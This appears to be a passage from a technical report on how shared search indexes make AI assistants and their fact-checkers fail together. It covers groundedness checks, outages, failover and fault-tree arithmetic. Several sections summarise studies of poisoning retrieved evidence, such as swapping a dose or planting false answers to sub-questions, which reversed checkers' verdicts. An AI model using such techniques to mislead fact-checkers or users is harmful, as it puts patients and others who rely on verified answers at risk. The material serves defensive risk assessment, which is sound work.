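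Suppliers may describe any of these as fact-checking, so a buyer has to ask what material the tool receives along with the answer. If a second model receives only the answer and the pages the assistant retrieved, and checks whether those pages support the answer, it is running a groundedness check, however capable it is.

### Groundedness checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a groundedness check as part of its Bedrock service. The check needs a reference source and the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists two filters, "grounding" and "relevance". The grounding filter tests whether the response is correct "based on the information provided in the reference source", according to Amazon's definition, which the technology news site The Stack quoted when the check was launched.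 The relevance filter tests whether the response addresses the question, and neither filter tests whether the reference source is true.

In the pharmacist's case, the reference source is the false page. The answer gives the same dose as the page and responds to the question, so it should pass both filters. The check is designed to pass a faithful summary even when the source is false. It might even block a correct answer if the assistant ignored the page and gave the right dose, 20 mg, from memory, because nothing in the reference source would support that figure.

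A groundedness check is useful when the assistant misreports a good source, for example by turning 40 mg a week into 40 mg a day. Microsoft sells a similar tool and describes the material it checks against as "trusted, user-provided sources". A hospital can reasonably trust its own prescribing manual in this way, but not whatever a web search returns.

Product descriptions sometimes blur the distinction between matching a source and being accurate. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* defines a grounded response as one that stays close to the given information, but it also suggests using the tool to confirm that answers to academic questions are "factually accurate". When Microsoft added a feature that corrects ungrounded text, it said the feature brought answers closer to their source documents but did not guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination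 'correction' tool*.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested how much a groundedness check, which uses a model to judge whether the retrieved documents support the answer, helps detect poisoned documents. Their tool combines this check with several tests of the documents themselves, such as whether they contradict one another. They asked the same 50 questions using a clean collection and one in which 30% of the documents were poisoned. The groundedness check alone caught none of the roughly 15 poisoned cases, while the full tool caught 40% of them and raised no false alarms.

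The full tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the documents:

| Change to the document | Poisoned cases caught |
|---|---|
| Added a command to the model | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53% |
| Added misleading qualifiers | 20% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% |

Changing 20 mg to 40 mg is a swap of the last type. It leaves no odd wording or formatting for the tool to detect. Each row has about 15 poisoned cases, so the percentages are rough, and the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. Giri and colleagues also counted a miss when the poisoned document never reached the tool, so the detection rates may be somewhat too low.

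Comparing retrieved passages with one another helps only when some of them are genuine. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested six detectors on cases where a model had given the attacker's chosen answer. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the best detector caught all 60 cases at a setting meant to raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases. When all five were planted, leaving no genuine passage for comparison, no detector caught more than 4 of 96 cases, even at a setting meant to allow 20% false alarms.

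### Checkers that run their own search

A fact-checker that searches the web takes a claim from the assistant's answer, such as "the maximum daily dose is 40 mg", turns it into queries and judges the claim by the results. If the claim came from a false page and the checker uses the same index as the assistant, it may retrieve that page again and treat it as confirmation. Its queries could make this more likely because they contain the false figure. In the planting experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the planted page appeared more often when the question used phrases from the page.

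*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on two research systems of this type, DEFAME and InFact. The researchers used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have judged. Each claim comes with an average of 823 items of evidence gathered through Google. For each system, the researchers kept only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

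Both systems split a claim into smaller questions, which gives them some protection. One claim in the collection is that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a statement that his friends confirm he wrote the letter. But a checker that asks where the story first appeared can still find that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website.

Fact2Fiction gets around this by splitting the claim in a similar way and planting false answers to the smaller questions. It also contradicts the reasons in the checker's explanation of its original verdict and plants more false passages for the questions that mattered most. The next table shows how often the attack reversed a correct verdict. For comparison, it includes a simpler checker that doesn't split claims.

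| False passages added, relative to genuine evidence | DEFAME | InFact | Simple checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 2% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| 4% | 58.4% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| 8% | 63.6% | 59.9% | 65.7% |

One per cent is about eight short passages per claim. At that level, false passages made up about a quarter of what InFact retrieved, yet they reversed nearly half of its verdicts. A checker can fail even when most of the evidence it retrieves is genuine.

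InFact's explanations helped the attacker. When the researchers spread the false passages evenly across the smaller questions instead of using the explanations to allocate them, the reversal rate at 1% fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Hiding the explanations would also hurt users, who need them to judge whether a verdict is sound.

These rates come from attacks aimed at the checker itself. A page written only to fool an assistant probably resembles the older PoisonedRAG method more closely, which reversed 33.5% of DEFAME's verdicts and 35.8% of InFact's at the 1% level. The rates also combine false claims the checker accepted with true claims it rejected. When the checker is reviewing an assistant's answers, accepting a false dose is usually more dangerous than rejecting a true one. As in the PoisonedRAG tests, the false passages went straight into the evidence collection rather than onto the open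 web. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

The best defence tested grouped the retrieved passages by similarity and removed tightly clustered ones. It cut the reversal rate at the 1% level to 26.0% for DEFAME and 26.6% for InFact. But both systems still gave wrong verdicts on about 47% of the claims, counting verdicts that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. Rewording the claim before checking it helped less, leaving a reversal rate of 39.4% for each system.

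### Replacing the evidence one document at a time

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, controlled the proportion of false evidence more precisely. They gave each checker 638 claims on subjects including medicine, politics and history, with three documents per claim, and replaced one, two or all three documents with poisoned ones. The most damaging method, on average, was to take a genuine document and alter the facts that decided the claim, such as a date or a quantity. The table shows accuracy under that attack when the checkers ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

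| Checking method | No false documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement from the documents | 52.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| Arguments for and against (RAFTS) | 49.8% | 31.5% | 26.5% | 12.2% |
| Each fact checked separately (SAFE) | 46.2% | 27.1% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| Evidence assessed in stages (STEEL) | 52.5% | 30.6% | 22.7% | 9.4% |

Accuracy was low even on clean evidence because a checker had to choose the exact label from six, ranging from "true" to "false" and including "uncertain". Random guessing would score about 17%, and all four methods scored lower than that with three false documents, which suggests they were following the altered facts.

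Exact scoring can overstate the damage because it treats "mostly false" and "true" as equally wrong when the correct label is "false". With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, one altered document cut RAFTS's accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%. When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for nearby labels, the drop was from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100.

More elaborate checking was not reliably safer. On clean evidence, SAFE used about four times as much text per correct verdict as the direct method, and it was less accurate at every level of this attack. STEEL resisted documents containing commands to the model. With GPT-5.4, its accuracy was 53.9% on clean evidence and 42.8% when all three documents contained commands, but it fell to 6.3% when all three contained altered facts. Giri and colleagues found the same weakness. A supplier's test against hidden commands is therefore poor evidence that its checker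 will notice a wrong dose.

Each false document the benchmark adds replaces a genuine one, so it resembles a search in which planted pages have displaced correct ones, as can happen in a data void. Missing evidence seems to be a problem for checkers more generally. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack to which claims that the evidence could not settle were especially vulnerable.

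Some attacks don't require a false page. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question than the user had asked. A page might correctly give 40 mg as the dose for another condition, and a checker that verified each sentence on that page would find nothing wrong. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) misled checkers by rewording the claim without changing its factual content, and found that the attacks carried over from one system to another. Two checkers with separate indexes could therefore still fail on the same wording.

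### Contaminated training evidence and recovery

Some checkers use a classifier trained on past claims and the evidence retrieved for them. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, studied what happens when false sentences enter that training evidence. They used two sets of claims paired with web reports, RAWFC (three possible labels) and LIAR-RAW (six), and added five false sentences for each training claim. The false sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW.

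The researchers measured performance by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls when a classifier assigns wrong labels or misses cases it should have labelled. In single runs, contamination reduced F1 by up to 15.2% on RAWFC and 46.9% on LIAR-RAW, relative to the scores before the attack. The larger drop was from 0.280 to 0.148, so the checker was already poor before the attack.

The evidence used at test time was clean, so the experiment shows that a checker that has learned from contaminated evidence can keep making mistakes after that evidence is gone. It did not measure how often a sound checker would fail when it encounters a new false page.

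Qazi and colleagues then tested filters, averaging the results of five runs. Their own filter, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the 10 that look least suspicious. A sentence looks suspicious if its meaning or vocabulary sets it apart from the others.

| Evidence set and retriever | Clean F1 | Contaminated F1 | F1 with GLAD | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | All |
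| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 73% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 80% |

GLAD made little difference to performance on clean evidence, so an operator could leave it on. An older filter, RAGDefender, caught only 27% to 38% of the false sentences, although its developers had reported 94% against a different attack. GLAD's performance could drop similarly, because the attackers in this study didn't know about it and didn't try to evade it.

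GLAD also treats the largest group of sentences with similar vocabulary as genuine. If planted pages supply most of the results, it could discard the true evidence. The study did not test this case.

### Reviewers that do not search

A second model that reviews answers from memory cannot retrieve a false page that is online today, which is its main advantage over a checker that shares the assistant's search index. If the model learned during training that a drug's maximum dose is 20 mg, it can flag an answer of 40 mg regardless of what the search service returns.

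However, the reviewer's memory may not cover the question. Wang and colleagues note that models judging claims from memory cannot reliably verify recent or obscure facts, and facts about a rarely prescribed medicine may well be obscure. If a regulator has recently changed the dose, the reviewer may reject a correct answer because it was trained on the old figure. The reviewer may also have learned the same error as the assistant, particularly if both models trained on the same mistaken Wikipedia article.

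In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) tested how well models judge a document without outside evidence. He gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios, each containing a misleading document, and asked whether the document should go into a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, including 61.7%, while three models included 98.3%.

Results on the ten healthcare scenarios varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4 included none of the documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro included three, and three other models included all ten. Newer models have since replaced many of these, and a reviewer asked only to look for errors might be stricter than a model preparing a summary. But the results are a reason not to assume that any capable model will recognise a false document.

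### The conditional miss rate

A checker's miss rate is the share of wrong answers it lets through. The rate a supplier reports may come from tests on errors unrelated to the checker's sources, such as the assistant's arithmetic mistakes or invented facts. The miss rate may be much higher for errors that come from a page the checker also retrieves.

Suppose a checker misses 10% of ordinary errors and 80% of errors from a shared page, and that 30% of the assistant's errors come from shared pages. Its overall miss rate is

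0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31.

If the assistant is wrong on 1 in 100 answers, 3.1 of every 1,000 answers will be wrong and still get past the checker. An analyst who used the 10% figure would expect only 1 in 1,000. Shared pages cause 30% of the errors before checking but 77% of those that remain after it (0.24 ÷ 0.31).

This also changes which improvements are worth making. A checker that caught every ordinary error would still miss 24% of all errors. Cutting the miss rate for shared pages from 80% to 40% would reduce the overall rate to 19%. A groundedness check that missed 10% of ordinary errors and every faithful repetition of a false page would have an overall miss rate of 37%.

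The 80% is invented. With 1% false evidence, Fact2Fiction reversed InFact's verdicts at a rate of 46%. If the checker missed shared-page errors at that rate instead, the overall rate would be about 21%. Neither 80% nor 46% should go into a real risk assessment, because the share of shared-page errors missed depends on how much correct material the checker finds. That share could easily exceed 80% in a data void.

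An organisation can use real errors to estimate how often its own checker approves wrong answers. For each wrong answer, it needs the pages the assistant retrieved, the pages the checker retrieved and the checker's verdict. It can then separate the errors that came from a shared page, or a copy of one, from the rest and calculate the checker's miss rate for each group. The checker's misses are all among the answers it approved, so someone must review a random selection of those by hand.

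### Should assistants fact-check everything they retrieve?

Schlichtkrull proposes that an AI assistant choose which retrieved claims are worth checking, look for outside evidence, examine who published the claim, reach a verdict and explain it to the user. His reasons are that filters that look for hidden commands cannot stop ordinary false claims, and that writing style is a poor guide to truth.

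His experiment gives some support to this proposal. He repeated the 60 scenarios with a sentence refuting the document, with a warning about its source, or with both. Averaged over the 19 models, the results were:

| Information given to the model | Misleading documents included |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Refutation | 39.0% |
| Source warning | 15.0% |
| Both | 4.7% |

But Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings himself, so the experiment tested only how models use a correct fact-check, which is easier than finding one. He acknowledges that the best automated systems judge only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment didn't measure how many honest pages the same warnings would lead a model to discard.

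An assistant that checks retrieved pages by running another search on the same index may find the same false page again. Schlichtkrull's stronger suggestion is to consult archives of earlier human fact-checks, such as Google's Fact Check Explorer. Misleading claims often recur, so someone may have investigated a rumour long before the assistant came across it. A page planted today cannot change a verdict that a fact-checker published last year, so the archive's errors should be more independent of the assistant's. The assistant should query the archive directly, because a general web search might return a planted page made to look like a fact-check.

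New claims have no earlier fact-checks to draw on. Schlichtkrull points out that researchers in automated fact-checking usually treat the use of earlier fact-checks as cheating for this reason. He gives the example of charity fraud, where donations peak immediately after a disaster, before anyone has had time to investigate a fake appeal. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, planted pages succeeded more often for breaking news than for any other kind of data void.

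Old claims can also be missing from an archive of fact-checks. Human fact-checkers have limited time and often prioritise the most harmful claims, so they may never have checked the maximum dose of a rarely prescribed medicine. For that question, the regulator's product information would be more useful than the archive.

An archive is therefore a good defence against false claims that keep coming back, such as those NewsGuard used to test chatbots on the Pravda network. It helps little in the data voids where a single planted page is most dangerous, so the system also needs a separate verdict for claims on which it finds no independent evidence. Software that records "no fact-check found" as a pass would approve the pharmacist's 40 mg dose. It should record the dose as unverified, so that the pharmacist knows to look it up elsewhere.

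## Outages and withdrawals of a shared search service

A shared search service can also fail by returning nothing. When Bing went down on 23 May 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, and the search engines DuckDuckGo and Ecosia all lost web search at the same time because they relied on it. A supplier can cause the same loss on purpose by closing a service. It can also let the service get worse, which is harder to notice.

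### The Bing outage of May 2024

Microsoft put the start of the outage at 05:10 UTC, according to status messages copied in IsDown's *Users may be unable to access the Microsoft Copilot service* (2024). OpenAI gave the same time and described a partial outage of ChatGPT's web browsing "due to Bing being unavailable", in a note that Slashdot's *Thursday's Bing API Outage Took Down DuckDuckGo, Copilot, and ChatGPT Search* quotes from The Verge. The outage lasted from about 10:10 pm to 6:50 am Pacific time, or 8 hours 40 minutes.

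The products recovered at very different times. The table below also draws on Schwartz's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage*, SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024), and a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), *(Resumed) Users may be unable to access the Microsoft Copilot service* (2024). The times in the university's notice are assumed to be local.

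| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May, 05:10 | Outage begins | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 10:15 | Bing works again for some users | Schwartz |
| 13:50 | ChatGPT's web search returns | OpenAI |
| About 14:30 | DuckDuckGo and Ecosia start to return | Slashdot |
| 16:00 | Copilot partly recovers | SiliconANGLE |
| 24 May, 00:05 | Copilot still fails in the Edge browser's sidebar and the Windows app | Microsoft |
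| 14:55 | Outage ends | CUHK |

Bing's website was working again for some people more than three and a half hours before ChatGPT's search came back. Anyone watching only the website could have concluded too early that the outage was over, so a monitor needs to test the interface that the assistant uses.

Microsoft found that part of the infrastructure handling Bing and Copilot requests was working poorly, and redirected traffic to healthy parts. It suspected a "service call issue" but was still looking for the root cause the next day. The trade news site DatacenterDynamics reported that Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, kept working. Lovejoy found that an alternative address for Bing worked while the main one didn't (*Bing down for many; Copilot, DuckDuckGo, and ChatGPT search too*), which suggests that the index was intact and the fault was in the route to it.

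An analyst can use OpenAI's statement to enter "Bing unavailable" in a fault tree as a shared cause, but without knowing the root cause, can't say much about how likely the same failure is to happen again.

The failure also looked different in each product. Copilot got stuck while loading, and DuckDuckGo showed an error after a long wait. Bing sometimes told people to check their spelling or keywords, as it might after a search with no matches. A fact-checker that received such a response could report that it had found nothing against the 40 mg dose, even though its search had failed.

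### The availability sum

A year has 8,760 hours. A service with one outage of 8 hours 40 minutes a year is therefore unavailable for

8.67 / 8,760 ≈ 0.00099, or about 0.1% of the time.

If two products use separate services with independent outages of this length, both are down for

0.00099 × 0.00099 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 31 seconds a year.

If both use the same service, they are both down for the full 8 hours 40 minutes, about 1,000 times as long.

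The 31 seconds is an average over many years, not the length of a typical outage. If each service fails once a year at a random time, the chance that the two outages overlap in a given year is 2 × 8.67 / 8,760, or about 0.2%. They would overlap about once in 500 years, for 4 hours 20 minutes on average.

The yearly percentage also does not reflect when people need the service. The Bing outage happened overnight in California, but in Britain it lasted from 6:10 am to 2:50 pm. A British clinic open from nine to five would have lost search for 5 hours 50 minutes of its working day. If the clinic opens 250 days a year, that is 0.29% of its opening hours, nearly three times the round-the-clock figure.

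Assuming one outage a year may also be too optimistic. ChatGPT's search had at least three incidents in eleven weeks of 2025. OpenAI's *Search is Partially Down for ChatGPT Users* (2025) records one of seven and a half hours on 8 August, and its *Partial Search Outage for ChatGPT Users* (2025) records another of about six hours on 11 August. IsDown's *Elevated error rates for web search* (2025) lists a third, of about two hours, on 24 October. All three were partial, so adding up the hours would overstate the loss. The published records give no causes, so these incidents are not evidence that a shared supplier failed.

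OpenAI reported that the second incident slowed responses both in ChatGPT and in software that used web search through its API. A company that checked ChatGPT's answers with a tool built on that API would have found both slow at the same time.

### Failures below the search service

Two search services with separate indexes can still run on the same cloud provider, or on providers that depend on each other. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, describes three recent failures of this kind of infrastructure:

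| Date | What failed | How it spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Google Cloud | A policy update with blank fields reached every region within seconds and triggered a software fault | About 3 hours |
| October 2025 | Amazon Web Services | A fault in the address system of one database service spread to other services in the region | More than 14 hours |
| November 2025 | Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites | A file used to manage bots doubled in size and crashed software across the network | Just over 3 hours for the main impact |

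The June failure also interrupted several Cloudflare services for 2 hours 28 minutes, because the storage they relied on failed along with Google Cloud. A customer that used both companies to protect itself from an outage could have lost services from both.

The October failure disrupted ChatGPT, which shows that an assistant can depend on a cloud region. Tauschek describes the effect on the whole product without singling out web search, so the case doesn't establish that ChatGPT's search supplier failed.

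These dependencies can cause most of the joint downtime. Suppose the two services with 31 seconds of joint downtime also share a cloud region that fails for three hours a year. Their joint downtime then rises to about three hours.

An infrastructure failure can also make the original websites unreachable. If Cloudflare stops delivering a regulator's site, an assistant probably can't fetch the page, no matter which search index found it. The caches that Chen and colleagues tested sometimes kept an error after the page was available again, so an assistant could be unable to read the page for longer than the website was down.

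### What an assistant does without search

Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forwards, from one failure to everything that could follow. Here it starts when the search service stops returning usable results, and the first branch is whether the assistant's software recognises the failure. If it doesn't, the assistant may treat the missing results as proof that no relevant page exists. If it does, there are four main outcomes:

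| What the assistant does | What the pharmacist sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shows an error | No answer | Delay |
| Refuses to answer | A statement that it could not find the dose | Delay |
| Uses another service | An ordinary answer with citations | The second service may return a false page, or may have failed too |
| Answers from memory | An answer that may look ordinary | The dose may be outdated or invented |

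Evidence on the last outcome comes from Unique, a company that sells AI assistants to financial firms. Its *Improving web search quality by switching to Brave or Perplexity* describes four tests of GPT-5.4 on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. In three of the tests, the model also received titles and short extracts from one search service, but it could not open the pages or search again.

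| Search results supplied | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 283 | 12 | 5 |
| Brave | 263 | 14 | 22 |
| Google Custom Search | 178 | 24 | 98 |
| None | 94 | 187 | 19 |

The model's instructions were to use only the supplied results and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. With no results, it still answered 281 questions and got two-thirds of those wrong. Unique suggests that the model can check itself against retrieved text and so detect when the answer is missing. That explanation was not tested separately.

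The 187 wrong answers overstate the risk for ordinary questions, because SimpleQA's developers wrote its questions to be hard to answer from memory. In Amani and colleagues' tests, Claude was about as factual without search as with it. Unique also asked each question only once, had GPT-5.4 grade its own answers, and offers the tested services on its platform. Still, the results show that telling a model to admit ignorance may not be enough when search fails.

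Answers from memory can account for most of the errors during an outage, even if there are few of them. Suppose an outage interrupts 1,000 searches. The assistant shows an error or refuses in 600 cases, uses another service in 200, and answers from memory in 200. If 5% of the answers from the other service are wrong, that is 10 wrong answers. At Unique's rate of 62%, 124 of the answers from memory are wrong. The shares and the 5% are invented, and a real analysis would need them from the organisation's own tests.

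These errors are less harmful if the assistant says that it couldn't search. If it gave this warning with half of its answers from memory, the number of wrong answers without a warning would fall from 134 to 72. Nobody appears to have published how often assistants give this warning. Unique counted refusals, which don't include cases where an assistant answers from memory and says so. Until someone measures the rate for a particular product, the cautious assumption is that the product gives no warning.

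### When a supplier withdraws the service

Microsoft gave about three months' notice before it closed the Bing Search API in August 2025. Google will close its Custom Search JSON API on 1 January 2027, according to Unique. Software that still depends on a search service when it is withdrawn loses search on a date known in advance, and the service does not return. A product that switches to a replacement a week late loses search for about 19 times as long as ChatGPT did in May 2024.

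A fault tree should therefore treat the closure as certain. The uncertain event is whether each product has a working replacement by that date. Two products may well both miss the date if the same team maintains them.

Microsoft and Google now encourage customers to use services that run their own searches, read the pages and return a summary. Unique compared these services with ordinary search services inside its own product, an assistant that could rewrite queries and open pages. The table gives each service's best result.

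| Service | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 94.3% | $5.28 |
| Perplexity | 93.3% | $5.27 |
| Google's summarising service | 92.6% | $19.66 |
| Microsoft's summarising service | 89.0% | $36.00 |
| Google Custom Search | 88.0% | $6.41 |

The small differences in accuracy may be due to chance, and they matter less for tracing shared sources than the form of the results. Neither summarising service provides a list of extracts comparable to an ordinary search result, so an analyst who switches to one may no longer be able to compare everything that two assistants retrieved, and may have to rely on the sources the summary names.

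Google's lawsuit against the reseller SerpApi could lead to a withdrawal with less notice. If a court ordered SerpApi to stop, all its customers would lose Google's results at the same time. SerpApi is also a poor backup for Google Custom Search, because both depend on Google's index, and Google is closing Custom Search and suing to stop SerpApi.

### Failover onto one remaining supplier

Failover means switching automatically to a second service when the first one fails. It helps only if the second service is still working. In May 2024, software that used DuckDuckGo as its backup for Bing would have lost both.

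Failover can also overload a healthy service. Suppose service A normally handles 60 requests a second and service B handles 25, with a maximum of 50. If A fails and all its customers have chosen B as their backup, B receives 85 requests a second and has to reject 35. If the customers' software then retries each rejected request twice, up to 70 more requests a second arrive. B's own customers start to have searches rejected, although they never used A.

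Tauschek warns that automatic failover and uncontrolled retries can overload an AI provider in this way. An outage at A then makes one at B more likely, even if the two companies share no equipment.

During the Bing outage, users received HTTP error 429 ("too many requests"), according to DatacenterDynamics. The error could mean that Bing was overloaded or that Microsoft was limiting traffic while it made repairs, so it doesn't show that excess demand caused the outage.

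Failover can remove the protection of using two indexes. Suppose an assistant uses Bing and its fact-checker uses Brave. If Bing fails and the assistant switches to Brave, both systems keep running but now share an index. The user sees an answer that appears to have passed the usual check. A log should therefore record which service supplied the results for each answer and each check.

Changing the search service may leave other parts shared. In Unique's assistant tests, a service called Tavily Extract read the pages found by Google, Brave and Perplexity. A company with this setup that switched between Brave and Perplexity would lose full pages from both if Tavily Extract failed.

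A withdrawal can make this kind of concentration permanent. Unique advises customers leaving Google Custom Search to choose Brave or Perplexity. Claude uses Brave, so if many developers take the same advice, products that once used a different index will start to share one with Claude. Each developer may get better results, but a hospital that compares several of these products will get less independent checking.

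### Changes that raise no alarm

A search service can become less useful while still responding. In Unique's first test, with the same model and questions, accuracy ranged from 59.3% with Google's extracts to 94.3% with Perplexity's. A supplier that changed how it chose its extracts could cause a similar drop without producing an error message.

One question was where the Canadian politician John Gilbert Layton grew up. Google, Brave and Perplexity all returned his Wikipedia page, so a count of shared pages would have shown complete agreement, but only Brave's and Perplexity's extracts included the town, Hudson. Google's extracts averaged 157 characters, Perplexity's 235 and Brave's 1,175, so choosing the right text seems to matter more than length.

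Assistants can partly make up for weak extracts by opening the pages. When Unique made its assistant open them, accuracy with Google rose to 88.0%, but it was only 82.0% when opening them was optional. A poor extract can hide the answer and make the page look not worth opening.

Much of Google's loss in the first test came from the 98 "I don't know" replies, so a sudden rise in refusals may be a useful warning that the search results have worsened. A change in ranking may not produce that warning, because the assistant can give a wrong answer as readily as before if a false page moves from tenth place to first.

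Returning fewer results can have a similar effect. Suppose a search for the pharmacist's medicine returns nine correct pages and one false page, which is ranked second. If the service cuts the list to the top five, the false page's share of the results doubles from 10% to 20%. If the only page with a correct dose for kidney patients was ranked sixth, the assistant no longer receives it. The cut applies to every assistant that uses the service, although those that send different queries may lose different pages.

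Websites can also reduce what a search service finds by blocking crawlers. A medicines regulator might do this to limit traffic, without knowing which assistants depend on its pages. Once an index drops the regulator's page, the health website that gives 40 mg may become the main source for the dose. If the regulator blocks all AI crawlers, several separate indexes could lose the correct page at about the same time. Searches would still return a full list of results at normal speed.

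A slow search service can be hard to classify as available or unavailable. During the incident of 11 August 2025, OpenAI reported that search availability had greatly improved, but responses remained slow for several hours afterwards. An assistant that waits a minute for results could still have used the service, while one that gives up after five seconds might have answered from memory. The supplier's uptime record could count the service as available in both cases, so the analyst also needs to know how long each assistant waits and what it does when it stops waiting.

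## Calculating the chance of failing together

To estimate the chance that two systems with a shared source will fail together, an analyst can give the source its own event in the fault tree and work out how each system behaves when the source fails. Another method is to use a single parameter, such as the beta factor, to cover every shared cause that the analyst can't list. A separate event requires more information but gives a more useful answer, so it is the better choice whenever the analyst can name the source.

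### Giving the shared page its own event

Suppose a hospital accepts a dose only when two assistants agree on it and an automated checker approves it. For 1% of questions, all three systems could find the same poisoned page. On those questions, the page misleads each assistant 60% of the time and the checker 80% of the time. On all other questions, each assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and the checker misses 10% of wrong answers. A real analysis would need measured rates in place of these invented ones.

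| | Poisoned page (1% of questions) | No poisoned page (99%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A is wrong | 60% | 1% | 1.59% |
| Assistant B is wrong | 60% | 1% | 1.59% |
| Checker misses a wrong answer | 80% | 10% | 10.7% |
| All three fail | 28.8% | 0.001% | 0.289% |

Separate tests of the three systems would produce the first three figures in the last column. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply them:

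0.0159 × 0.0159 × 0.107 ≈ 0.000027, or 0.0027%.

That is about 1 question in 37,000. The correct calculation handles the two kinds of question separately and then adds the results:

P(all fail) = P(page) × P(all fail given page) + P(no page) × P(all fail given no page)

= 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1

= 0.00288 + 0.0000099 ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29%.

The true figure is about 1 question in 346, which is 107 times the estimate the analyst got by multiplying the overall rates. If the hospital asks 100,000 questions a year, about 289 wrong doses will get past all three systems, while the analyst would expect about 3.

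Questions with a poisoned page account for 99.7% of these joint failures, so halving the number of such questions would cut the total almost in half. Halving both assistants' ordinary error rates would reduce the total only from 0.289% to 0.288%, although each assistant would score noticeably better in its own tests.

The calculation still multiplies 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which treats the three systems as independent once the page exists, but they may not be. Suppose the shared index returns the page 80% of the time, either to all three systems or to none. When it does, the page misleads each assistant 75% of the time and the checker every time. Each system's failure rate is unchanged, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But all three now fail together on 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 1 = 45% of the questions with a page, and the total rises from 0.29% to 0.45%. An analyst with access to the search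 results should therefore use "the index returns the page" as the shared event, instead of "the page exists".

Even without knowing how the systems' failures depend on one another once the page exists, an analyst can set an upper limit on joint failures. The three systems cannot all fail together more often than the least easily misled one fails, so the page can cause joint failures on at most 60% of the questions it affects, or 0.6% of all questions.

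An error in another shared source can be treated as a separate event with its own failure rates. For example, the checker may accept an error from Wikipedia more often than one from an unknown site. Rare causes seldom coincide, so calculating each one's contribution separately and adding them up is usually accurate enough.

### Using a beta factor for causes nobody can list

The analyst can't include an event for a false page that nobody has found, or for a search index that a supplier won't name. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with pumps and valves. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first US guidance on modelling common-cause failures to 1975 and lists several later guides.

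The simplest of the nuclear methods assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to shared causes and treats the rest as independent. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a company that sells reliability software, calls this an approximation. If Q is the chance that one component fails, then for two similar components

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both components fail at the same time for separate reasons. With Q = 1% and β = 0.1, the chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%. If their failures were independent, it would be 0.01%.

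To estimate β for two assistants, the hospital can ask both the same questions and count the questions that only one gets wrong (n₁) and those that both get wrong (n₂):

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂).

Joint failures are multiplied by 2 because each one is a failure of two assistants. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, exactly one assistant is wrong on 26 and both are wrong on 4. The estimate of β is then 8/34, or about 0.24. Because four is such a small count, a second test of the same size could plausibly produce anywhere from 1 to 10 joint failures, which would put β between 0.07 and 0.43 if the other count stayed the same. The analyst should run the fault tree calculation over that whole range.

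Not every failure with a shared cause is a joint failure. In the hospital example, the poisoned page causes 38% of each assistant's errors (0.006 ÷ 0.0159), but it sometimes misleads only one assistant, so both are wrong in only 23% of the cases where a given assistant errs. Using 0.38 as the beta factor would give a 0.61% chance that both assistants are wrong, when the actual chance is 0.37%. The beta factor should therefore come from counts of joint failures, not from the share of errors traced to a common source.

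The formula suits two similar assistants better than an assistant and a checker. Nuclear analysts apply it to groups of components that are usually alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and they often treat them as identical. An assistant that is wrong on 1.6% of questions and a checker that misses 10.7% of errors are not identical. For that pair, it is simpler to measure how often the checker approves the assistant's own errors.

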